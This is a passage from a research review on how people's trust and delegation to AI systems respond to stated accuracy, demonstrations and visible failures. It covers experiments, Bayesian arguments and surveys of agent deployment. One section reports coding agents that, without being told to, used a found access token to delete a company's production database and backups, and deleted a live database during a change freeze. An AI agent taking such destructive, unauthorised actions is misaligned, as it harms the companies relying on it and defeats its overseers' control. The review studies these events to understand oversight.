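| Stated accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be zero) | 0.27 |
| Confidence score, high or low | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.56 |

Observed accuracy had about four times as much effect on switching as stated accuracy. The observed scores were 40 percentage points apart and the stated ones only 30, but adjusting for this still leaves observed accuracy with about three times the effect per point.

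Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that workers may have relied too much on a small number of trials. That criticism seems too harsh when the scores are this far apart. A score of 19 out of 20 favours a 90% accurate model over a 60% accurate one by about 550 to 1, and a score of 11 out of 20 favours the 60% model by about 3,000 to 1. Twenty trials are plenty to tell these two models apart, though too few to tell a 70% model from a 90% one.

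The confidence scores showed the opposite pattern, changing what workers believed about each prediction more than either accuracy figure did but having no clear effect on whether workers followed it. People may switch only when their belief passes some threshold, so a belief can rise without changing what they do. Or workers may have just repeated the score on the screen when asked for a number. Anyone who measured only beliefs would have wrongly concluded that the confidence score had the most influence on workers' decisions.

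These experiments compared a long track record from somewhere else with a short one from the worker's own tasks. Neither was a demonstration, because workers saw the model's predictions without learning which ones were right, and then read a single summary of its accuracy on the first 20. People gave the short record more weight, possibly because it was more relevant to them. We can't tell from this how they would react to a success picked to impress them.

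### Being told about reliability and experiencing it

The description–experience gap is a well-established finding in research on gambling and other risky choices. People who read the odds typically act as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while those who learn the odds by trying repeatedly tend to do the reverse, partly because they may never see the rare outcome. If an AI fails once in 100 tasks, someone who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. That person may delegate more readily than a colleague who has only read the failure rate.

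Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, applied this idea to software that warns people about phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords and other data. In an earlier abstract, Chen, Xiong and colleagues noted that most researchers had varied a system's reliability only through experience, although in practice operators can often be told how reliable it is. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* describes a design that separates the effects of description and experience. The experimenters varied how reliable the warnings were, whether users were told the reliability figure, and whether users received feedback on their choices. They measured trust and reliance separately, and distinguished systems that raise false alarms from those that miss attacks.

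A stated reliability figure can also be wrong. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers led people to expect that an automated system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when it was actually 75% reliable. They tracked how people perceived and used the system over time.

Even a perfect reasoner would take longer to correct the figure that was too low. A failure is 2.5 times as likely from a 75% system as from a 90% one, so failures quickly discredit the 90% figure. A success is only 1.25 times as likely from a 75% system as from a 60% one. On average, the evidence favours the true 75% figure by 19 to 1 after about 32 tasks when the alternative is 90%, and after about 59 tasks when it is 60%. In ordinary use the difference could be larger, because people who avoid a system they think is poor don't see it succeed.

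### From belief to delegation

The speed-dating workers saw the model's answer before deciding whether to follow it, so they were taking advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied delegation more directly. Its 240 participants had to decide, before seeing the AI's answer, whether they or the AI would answer each question.

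Every participant did ten tasks of each of three kinds, in varying order: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The AI was really a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. Altogether they made 7,200 decisions.

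Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one kind of task to the next. If they finished one kind with an estimate 10 points higher, they started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. The AI got more than two-thirds of the grammar tasks wrong, but someone who finished the picture questions thinking it was 90% accurate would start the grammar tasks about 9 points more optimistic than someone who thought it was 60% accurate.

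Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This standard is too strict for participants who did not know that. Real AI models that are strong in one area are often strong in others, so success at one task is some evidence about another. It would still be a mistake to carry over too much, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides some evidence that people do. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen evidence to the contrary.

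Within each kind of task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. To calculate the correct change, Biswas and colleagues used participants' initial answers about how much one success or failure would alter their estimate, which show how much weight each person gives to their initial belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 60% accurate and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed tasks. If the AI then fails once, the estimate should drop to 6/11, or about 55%. A person who moves half as far would stop at about 57%.

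This caution seems hard to reconcile with the strong reaction to feedback in the speed-dating experiments. The difference may be partly due to how people received the evidence. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw successes and failures one at a time, while the speed-dating workers read one summary percentage. The coin experiments suggest that people notice a percentage more than the number of cases behind it. The experiments differed in many other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess.

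Participants' beliefs then predicted whether they delegated. Biswas and colleagues estimate that a participant with an even chance of delegating would have about a 59% chance if they rated the AI's accuracy 20 points higher, and about a 42% chance if they were instead 20 points more confident in their own ability. The AI's actual performance in the previous kind of task had no separate influence on participants' starting beliefs in the next one, once Biswas and colleagues accounted for how well participants thought it had performed.

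Participants were somewhat optimistic about the AI before they saw any evidence. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began a task with an estimate about 8 points higher. This trust also makes the link between belief and delegation harder to interpret, because Biswas and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random. People who like automation may both rate the AI more highly and delegate more for other reasons.

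### High trust without full delegation

People sometimes trust an AI's answer but still want to check it. In Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, 56 people, mostly engineering students, each watched seven short videos of everyday activities. For each video, they inspected an AI's answer to a question about it and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully.

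Participants chose verification in 59% of the 392 trials, rejection in 29% and full delegation in 12%. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% interval 7 to 31). But in 79% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants wanted to keep control. Even at the highest rating, they chose full delegation in only 27 of 64 trials. They chose full delegation with low trust just three times.

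The participants were answering a hypothetical question, and checking took them no effort. Someone with 200 real videos to get through might delegate more at the same level of trust. Participants became slightly more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust didn't rise. The design can't show whether they were learning, getting used to the AI or getting tired. Chiatti and colleagues propose that future studies record what people do during a task, including which parts they hand over, what they check and when they take control back. They call these records delegation traces, but have not yet tested the method.

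In an early 2026 experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions explaining their preferences to an AI. They then picked one of two AI agents to choose new lotteries for them, knowing that one would see only their earlier choices and the other only their written instructions. A lottery chosen by the agent they picked could determine part of their pay.

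The agent given people's earlier choices predicted their later ones correctly 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given written instructions. The better agent varied from person to person. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the better agent for them, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Roughly a third of all participants delegated to the agent that was worse for them.

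People's choices followed their beliefs, since 82% picked the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But they had little basis for those beliefs, because nobody had seen either agent make a decision. "Showing" in the paper's title refers to the person showing the AI their past choices. The agents also differed by only 3 percentage points on average, so even a few trial runs would not have reliably revealed the better one. The experiment suggests that without a demonstration or a track record, people delegate hardly better than chance when the agents are this close.

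### What people infer from one answer

The experiment most like a demonstration is a survey of what people conclude from a single answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that connects the answer someone has seen to their belief about another question.

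The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. When they paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate, so one answer doesn't necessarily make people think a model is good at everything. To find more informative pairs, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose further questions during the survey. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, the final version could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

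People's inferences were often sensible but wrong for the model. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly calculated how much of each extra dollar of income people would spend, which made respondents more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. It then got an arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one. A person who could do the first task in each pair could nearly always do the second.

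Such patterns can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind. After a few questions, a user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, gives it those 100 tasks and gets 100 right answers. The same user concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 tasks, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

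Whether that is worse depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs nothing, the stronger model earns $200 and the weaker one $100. If each mistake costs $1, both earn $100. If each costs $5, the stronger model loses $300 while the weaker one still earns $100. The stronger model can do everything the weaker one can, and its loss comes entirely from the extra tasks the user wrongly gave it.

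To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's predicted beliefs matched their answers. For each question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight given to the model's errors. The researchers divided the average by its highest possible value, so a perfect match would score 1. A higher α represents a more cautious user, who delegates only when b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1 that threshold is 50%, and if α is 99 it is 99%. The table compares GPT-4 with two weaker models.

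| Confidence required to delegate | Alpaca 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely where mistakes have serious consequences.

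The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the example suggests. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013. At that threshold, nearly all of the score depends on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. People's predicted confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for both models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4. Because the score is an average over errors, it also barely reflects that GPT-4 makes fewer of them, so a cautious user could still encounter fewer mistakes in total with GPT-4.

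Vafa and colleagues also simulated the delegation, using BERT to predict what people would believe and assuming that people would delegate whenever that belief passed the threshold. Respondents judged unnamed models from one answer, whereas a real user can ask more questions and usually knows which model they are using. Today's models are also far more capable than the eight in the study, and people have had more practice at guessing where models fail. The study's lasting contribution is probably its method, which could show whether newer models fail where people expect.

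*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers one explanation for why people generalise badly from what an AI does. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), reports laboratory evidence that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI. When an AI fails at something easy, they expect it to fail at harder things too, and may reject a system that is good overall. Demonstrations can lead to the reverse error. If an AI does something that would take a human expert years to learn, viewers may assume that it can also do what any beginner can.

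Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Its unhelpful answers reduced users' trust and later use significantly more when they were less like the answers a person might have expected, even though they were no less informative than the other unhelpful answers. Users judged the AI partly by how human its mistakes looked, which is a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes.

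None of these experiments compares a selected demonstration with a reliability figure. Vafa and colleagues showed people single answers but gave them no figure for the model's accuracy, while workers in the speed-dating experiment had figures but no selected demonstration. A direct test could use an AI that has completed 700 of 1,000 comparable tasks correctly. One group would watch it succeed at a task the experimenters picked, another would read the figure, a third would get both and a fourth neither. Everyone would then decide, with money at stake, how many new tasks to give it.

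The most informative comparison would be between people who read only the figure and people who also watched the success. A hand-picked success adds almost no evidence beyond the figure, so any extra delegation in the second group would measure how far the demonstration moved people beyond what the evidence justified. In the B-12 experiments, a success story made no material difference to people who already had the statistic, but they were reading about a patient rather than watching a machine work.

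## Why can one visible failure outweigh a good record?

A visible failure demonstrates that a system can go wrong in a particular way, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that will happen. People sometimes react as if it showed both. A strong reaction can still be right, because one failure may reveal a cause that will recur or a kind of harm nobody had planned for.

### Algorithm aversion

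Algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, people played an admissions officer and predicted MBA students' percentile rank among their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

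In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's (usually their own).

The model was more accurate every time. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model win. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Within this group, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

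Participants who saw the model's results were right to lower their opinion of it. In the first experiment, those who had seen no results expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Those who had seen its results expected 28%, and the actual figure was about 18%. Their mistake was in comparing the model with themselves, because their own forecasts came that close only about 14% of the time. People who had seen both the model's results and their own still rated the model as more accurate, but they were among the least likely to bet on it.

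These experiments also didn't test one failure after a good record. The model's predictions for the students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, only slightly better than the error of about 25 from guessing the 50th percentile for everyone. Participants who abandoned the model were leaving a mediocre forecaster for a worse one. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would presumably keep using an algorithm if its advantage were large enough.

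Later research suggests that people don't dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which participants who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in people. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. Another meta-analysis, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach.

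People do not always overreact to errors, either. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

| Errors seen in ten | Average bid | Value of a try at the success rate just seen |
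|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell by 6 cents while the value of a try fell by 20 cents. Participants were cautious throughout, perhaps because they had to write the prompts themselves, but they lowered their bids too little in response to the extra errors. Everyone saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first one lowered bids. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised Anthis and colleagues.

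People also tolerate errors better when they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone ready to drop an AI system after a mistake might therefore keep using it if it had less authority.

### The timing and severity of an error

The same error can reduce trust more if it comes last. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators looking for security threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm, which was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. Control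 groups saw no mistakes. The two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (counting no mistake as one) made 16 conditions, with about 23 people in each.

Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

A severe failure is a good reason to delegate less, but the timing of a failure is harder to justify as a reason. Thirteen correct answers and one mistake support the same estimate of accuracy in any order, unless the system is changing, and a single mistake can't establish a trend. An early mistake lets people watch the system recover. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging results to end on a success, and a seller could do the same in a demonstration.

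The evidence that late errors do more harm is tentative. In the military setting, trust was a statistically significant 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. The corresponding 0.55-point drop in the social media setting could have been chance, so the study doesn't establish that timing matters only when the stakes are high. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant. They also cite a robot study in which severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning.

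### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His 1993 research on nuclear power found that bad news affected people's trust far more than good news did. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found a similar asymmetry among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence that people's responses depended on their initial trust in an industry as well as the type of news.

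Statistics partly justify giving one failure more weight than one success. Suppose we don't know whether a system fails once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100. A failure is ten times as likely at the higher failure rate, while a success is only 1.009 times as likely at the lower one. It therefore takes about 255 successes to cancel the evidence from one failure.

A drop in trust that looks like an overreaction can be reasonable. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot was 65.3 before it had done anything, 76.5 after a successful delivery, and then 57.0 after a failed one. Suppose these ratings were percentage estimates of the robot's chance of success. A person who gave the initial 65.3% as much weight as about two observed tasks would, by Bayes' rule, move to 76.5% after the success and then to 57.8% after the failure. An apology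 and a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, which is harder to defend because neither was evidence that the robot would do better next time.

If a failure affects trust only somewhat more than a success does, that difference can't explain why one failure would outweigh a long record. In the computer model behind *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure affected trust 1.5 times as much as a success. When the robot was 90% reliable, total losses of trust came to only 13% of total gains, because failures were rare.

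Slovic's idea of signal value helps explain the larger reactions. An accident has high signal value if people think it provides new information about how likely similar or worse accidents are. His examples include the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, while a small accident at a nuclear plant can make people doubt that the technology is under control.

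Slovic's research also found that hazards seem riskier when they are unfamiliar and when people dread them, for example because they could be catastrophic and are hard to control. AI agents are new, and most users can't see why they act as they do, so their failures are likely to have high signal value. Whether people should treat a particular failure as a warning depends on what it reveals.

### How far should one failure move an estimate?

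Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every failure rate as equally likely at the outset (a uniform prior), also covers records with failures in them. After f failures in n tasks, the estimated failure rate is

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 successes, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. If the next task fails, it becomes 2/23, or 8.7%.

| Record before the failure | Estimate before | Estimate after | Clean tasks needed to return to the old estimate |
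|---|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 4.5% | 8.7% | 21 |
| 1,000 successes | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1,001 |

The failure roughly doubles the estimated failure rate for both systems, but it may change the decision for only one. If a check costs $20 and a failure costs $400, delegation is worthwhile as long as the failure rate is below 5%. The failure moves the system with the short record above that threshold and leaves the other far below it. If a failure costs $13,000, the threshold is about 0.15%. The failure then moves the system with the long record above the threshold, while the system with the short record was already above it.

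Later failures have a smaller relative effect. A second failure raises the estimate by about half, and a third failure raises it by about a third. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research that fits this pattern, in which trust in robots fell most sharply after the first failure. But Biswas and colleagues' delegation experiment showed that people don't always adjust as much as the evidence warrants.

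### When a larger reaction is right

The formula treats all tasks as alike, so it understates the problem when a failure has a specific cause that will recur. Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 tasks and then fails the first time it encounters an expired password. For tasks with expired passwords, its record is one failure in one attempt, and the formula gives an estimated failure rate of 67%. If 1% of future tasks will involve expired passwords, the estimated overall failure rate is about 0.77%, nearly four times the 0.20% in the table. The sensible response is to withdraw the agent's authority over those tasks and leave it in place for the rest.

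A larger reaction is also right when the harm is worse than anyone thought possible. Suppose managers believed no error could cost more than $1,000. At a failure rate of 0.10%, they would expect to lose at most $1 per task. Then one error costs $1 million. The estimated failure rate doubles to 0.20%, but if one future failure in ten is equally bad, the expected loss rises to about $200 per task.

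### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A production database holds the live data customers depend on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it also deleted backups.

Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, published Abdelwahab's account of the deletion, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole Railway account, and the agent deleted a database without being told to. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the data immediately.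 Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

The incident proved that an agent with enough access can delete a company's live data in the course of an unrelated job. Nobody can now assume this is impossible, however many clean sessions they have seen. Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The products were different, but both agents could make destructive changes to live systems without a person approving them.

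The deletion did not show how often coding agents cause such failures, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which one was possible. Suppose there had been a million. If the risk were one in a million per session, the chance of at least one deletion would be 63%. If it were one in 1,000, at least one would be practically certain. News that a deletion occurred therefore favours the higher rate by only 1.6 to 1. But the higher rate would also produce about 1,000 deletions, so a small number of public reports points towards the lower rate, provided that most victims report them publicly.

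PocketOS itself had much stronger evidence about its own setup. If it had run 1,000 sessions, a deletion would have been about 630 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Other companies had reason to react just as strongly if they also kept a powerful token where an agent could find it. Unlike Jamie's failed treatment in the B-12 experiments, the deletion was new information because no published failure rate already included it.

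It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to the AI model. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database quote the agent's written admission that it had "violated every principle I was given". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what led to the action. The token and the missing delay are easier to verify, and a company can fix both without knowing how often the agent fails. With a 48-hour delay, the same mistake might cause a few hours of disruption, as long as someone notices it in time.

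## What evidence do organisations act on when they adopt AI?

Organisations that adopt AI seem to rely mostly on how their own staff judge its work and on how easily it fits into what they already do. Many have no formal track record for a system when they start using it. Statistics change some decisions, but organisations often fail to act on good results when that would take extra work. The evidence comes mainly from surveys, interviews and usage logs, which show what people did more reliably than why they did it.

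### How companies check their AI agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied AI agents that organisations were already using. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in full or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Some teams without benchmarks therefore still had statistics from A/B tests, which are often relevant because they come from real use.

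In the survey, 74% of respondents used people to evaluate their agent's work, and 52% used an AI model as a judge. Pan and colleagues describe these agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the percentages don't show which one they relied on most. Only 31 people answered the question, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could have been anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

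The interviews suggest that teams rely on people to evaluate agents because most agents' work can't be tested quickly. A coding agent's work can at least partly be tested by running the code. But one team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes are discovered only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Building a benchmark for this kind of work took months of collecting and labelling data. Another team customises its agent for each client, so a benchmark built for one client would be of little use for the next.

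Most teams also had not tested whether the agent does better than what it replaces, which is the comparison that matters most for delegation. Only 39% of the surveyed systems had been compared with existing software or human workers, and 26% of respondents said that no meaningful comparison existed. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. That figure is weaker evidence for agents than it looks, because a team that preferred the alternative would probably not have deployed an agent and so would not be in the sample.

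Teams made up for thin evidence by granting little authority. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. One agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. About half of the agents serve the organisation's own employees, and interviewees said they had deployed agents internally first because errors there do less harm and experts are available to catch them. These limits are sensible when a system's reliability is unknown, but as with any supervised track record, the results reflect the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers.

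Upgrades make the shortage of evidence worse. Pan and colleagues found that new models could break agents that had worked with the old ones, so one team kept the old models running alongside the new ones. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that a model update had improved their product, seven had no explicit criteria for judging it, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. A company in this position cannot sensibly decide how much to discount its old track record after an upgrade, because it has no tests it can repeat on the new version.

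Many teams start by trying the system out. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 12 of them started with informal "vibe checks". A vibe check is close to a demonstration that decision-makers run for themselves. They pick the tasks and see the failures, but the sample is still small and there is usually no agreed standard for success.

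Some of these checks were more careful than their name suggests. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for many characters and scored each result out of ten in a spreadsheet. The scores were still a matter of taste, but they covered failures as well as successes. Sellers usually give demonstrations to show what a product does well, but another interviewee deliberately showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and think about how to limit the damage.

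The same interviewees had little use for standard benchmarks, which one called "bordering on useless" for their purposes. Six consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, so statistics helped narrow the options even where they didn't settle the decision. Some interviewees also used numbers to defend projects, though this may not be the evidence that persuaded their teams to start them. One used evaluations to make "data backed cases" for continued funding. Another team reported an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, because it wanted a single number for colleagues who might not know what an F1 score was.

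Neither group of interviewees was a random sample. Pan and colleagues also looked only at systems that had reached pilot or full use, so they cannot show that human checking and limited autonomy make a deployment succeed, since abandoned projects may have used the same practices.

### Learning, habit or self-selection?

Usage logs show how people change the authority they give an agent as they use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%.

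Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the two changes together as a shift in supervision, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

After 750 sessions without a serious failure, a user can reasonably estimate by the rule of three that the rate of serious failures is below about 0.4%, as long as the user would have noticed such a failure and the agent and the work have stayed much the same. Few buyers of AI see a track record that long on their own tasks.

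The same figures could arise even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 20% of new users approve everything automatically, 80% approve each action by hand, and no one changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who do. Those who approve by hand might well give up sooner if they dislike constant prompts. Following the same users from their first session would distinguish self-selection from a change in behaviour.

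The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Not every interruption catches a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

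Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, gives some idea of how much such differences between users can matter. It uses an AI model to rate how well each user understood the task. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices, a difference of 140%. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over four steps. So a good part of the raw gap seems to come from who the experts are and what they work on. The rating measures knowledge of the task rather than experience with Claude Code, so a veteran user can still be rated a novice at a particular job.

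Habit is another possible explanation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid participants, in which one request per session was replaced by a plainly dangerous command. Participants refused it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests, although the command was just as dangerous. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

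Some practitioners describe supervising AI agents less over time, both out of habit and because the agents have performed reliably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents for software work and then surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. The second finding shows people learning from a track record, though it may be a very short one.

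Other interviewees were tired or in a hurry. One had stopped caring about requests because they all looked alike, and another described skipping review altogether with three hours left to deliver. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. A product that asked for approval less often because users kept granting it would be responding partly to their fatigue.

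Default settings also affect how much freedom users give the agent. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the approval prompts with an automated check as the default on several of its plans. A user who never opens the settings now gives the agent more freedom than they would have a month earlier, without having seen any new evidence. The earlier default affected the February figures in the opposite direction, since some new users approved actions by hand only because the product was set up that way.

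Anthropic was studying its own customers and product, and it has a commercial interest in people giving the agent more to do. It acknowledges several of the alternative explanations, including the default settings. It also reports that between August and December 2025 its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people having been right to step back, but the agent also improved over those months, and an AI model judged which sessions had succeeded. The logs are good evidence that experience and authority rise together in software work, but much weaker evidence that the extra authority matches what the users had learned.

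### What developers say they want first

When asked in advance, most developers would keep the final say over AI work. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft. In 74% of 1,535 responses about particular tasks, developers would not let AI work take effect without a person's approval. In another 10%, they would let the AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

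Some factors that predicted these answers had little to do with evidence about the AI. Developers one standard deviation more tolerant of risk had roughly 40% higher odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy, and those one standard deviation more experienced with AI tools had about 30% higher odds. People who found a task mentally demanding were more willing to let the AI make the decisions in it, which seems to reflect a wish for relief more than a judgement that the AI is reliable. People who felt personally accountable for a task were less willing to let the AI produce the work at all.

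*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they actually give their AI agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. If developers were matching authority to the agent's reliability at each activity, the activity would probably matter more. However, the developers used different agents on different projects. About 70% of the variation also remained unexplained, and this includes any differences in how each developer treated particular activities.

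Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy. They sorted 175 written answers into four categories, and some answers fit more than one.

| What developers wanted | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Getting the work right, checking it and remembering the project | 66% |
| Observable | Showing what the agent does and why, and asking instead of guessing | 35% |
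| Bounded | Permissions, checkpoints and protection for sensitive data | 34% |
| Reversible | Undoing mistakes or limiting the damage | 19% |

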